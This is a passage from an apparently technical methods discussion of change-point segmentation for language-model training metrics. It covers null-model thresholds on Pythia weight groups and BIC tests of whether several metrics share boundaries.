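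A null model can even create an apparent event. To judge how predictable the weight changes in one part of a network were, Wang and colleagues compared groups of weights with randomly reshuffled groups, keeping each weight's trajectory the same. In the attention matrices of the 70M Pythia model, the number of groups that stood out from this null model fell from 51 to 3 between steps 19,000 and 20,000. The measured value hardly changed, going from 0.9959 to 0.9952, but the threshold from the reshuffled groups dropped from 0.9937 to 0.7201. This was apparently because about 1% of the weights, with large and coordinated changes, had come to dominate the reshuffled groups. A plot of the calibrated result alone would have suggested that the original groups had become less predictable. Researchers should therefore plot the measurement and its null threshold separately.

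### Shared or separate boundaries

Joint segmentation reduces the risk of false alarms from testing many metrics separately. If a researcher tests 14 independent metrics at the 5% level, there is a 51% chance of at least one false alarm. A single joint test keeps that chance at 5%, and pooling the metrics also makes weak shared changes easier to detect. But the model assumes that all metrics have the same boundaries, so its results can't be used as evidence of shared boundaries.

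A change in one metric can be enough to create a shared boundary. Under the BIC, a new segment for 14 metrics adds 14 means and one position, which raises the penalty by 15 × ln 154 = 76. A single metric that jumps by 1.4 standard deviations halfway through a run improves the fit by about that much, so the model draws a boundary through all 14 metrics although the other 13 did not change. Researchers should at least report how much each metric contributes to each boundary.

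Testing whether the metrics change together requires a second model in which each metric has its own boundaries. For the same number of boundaries per metric, the comparison is

gain = lowest total cost with shared boundaries − sum of the lowest costs for each metric separately.

Giving each metric its own boundary can't worsen the fit, because the separate boundaries can always coincide. Even if all 14 metrics jump at the same checkpoint, each will fit slightly better when its boundary can shift to match its own noise. If the jumps are clearly visible and the noise is independent, this improves the fit by at most about 3 per metric on average. The shared boundary gains the same amount by fitting noise, so the net improvement is at most about 39. The BIC penalty for the 13 extra positions is larger, at 13 × ln 154 ≈ 65, so the BIC would usually favor the shared boundary, which is the correct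 choice in this case.

Suppose seven metrics jump at checkpoint 60 and the other seven at checkpoint 70, all by one standard deviation. Any shared boundary between the two checkpoints puts 70 values in the wrong segment, which adds about 70 to the cost. Together with the chance improvement, this is usually enough for the BIC to select separate boundaries. If the jumps are only half as large, the misplaced values add just 17.5, and the BIC would usually select a shared boundary that doesn't exist. When the jumps are small, selection of a shared boundary is therefore weak evidence that the metrics changed at the same time.

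A model between these extremes would be more informative. It gives each boundary a common date, lets each metric change a little before or after it, and estimates the typical lag from the data. A lag of zero means the metrics fully share their boundaries, and a very large lag means the boundaries are unrelated. The model would give an estimate such as "within two checkpoints" instead of a yes or no.

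The BIC threshold of 65 is unreliable for real training metrics because their noise is correlated between checkpoints and between metrics. Simulation gives a better threshold. A researcher can fit the shared-boundary model, generate artificial runs from it with realistic noise, and calculate the gain for each run. If the real gain is larger than in 95% of the simulations, the boundaries are probably not shared.

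Steady drift can produce false evidence of shared boundaries in this test. If 14 metrics all rise in a straight line, a model with constant levels splits each of them at the same evenly spaced points. The comparison then favors the shared-boundary model, although none of the metrics has a boundary. The comparison is only meaningful with models that allow slopes within a phase.

The published training maps don't compare shared and separate boundaries. The 14M *PolyPythias* would suit this comparison, because the timing of the transition from state 1 to state 2 varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 3.5 checkpoints. A researcher could estimate when the transition occurs separately in two metrics that have no algebraic connection. If both metrics follow the same event in each run, the estimates might differ by about one checkpoint within a run, but by about four when the metrics come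 from different seeds. If the gap is as large within runs as between them, the two metrics have similar average timing but don't change together.
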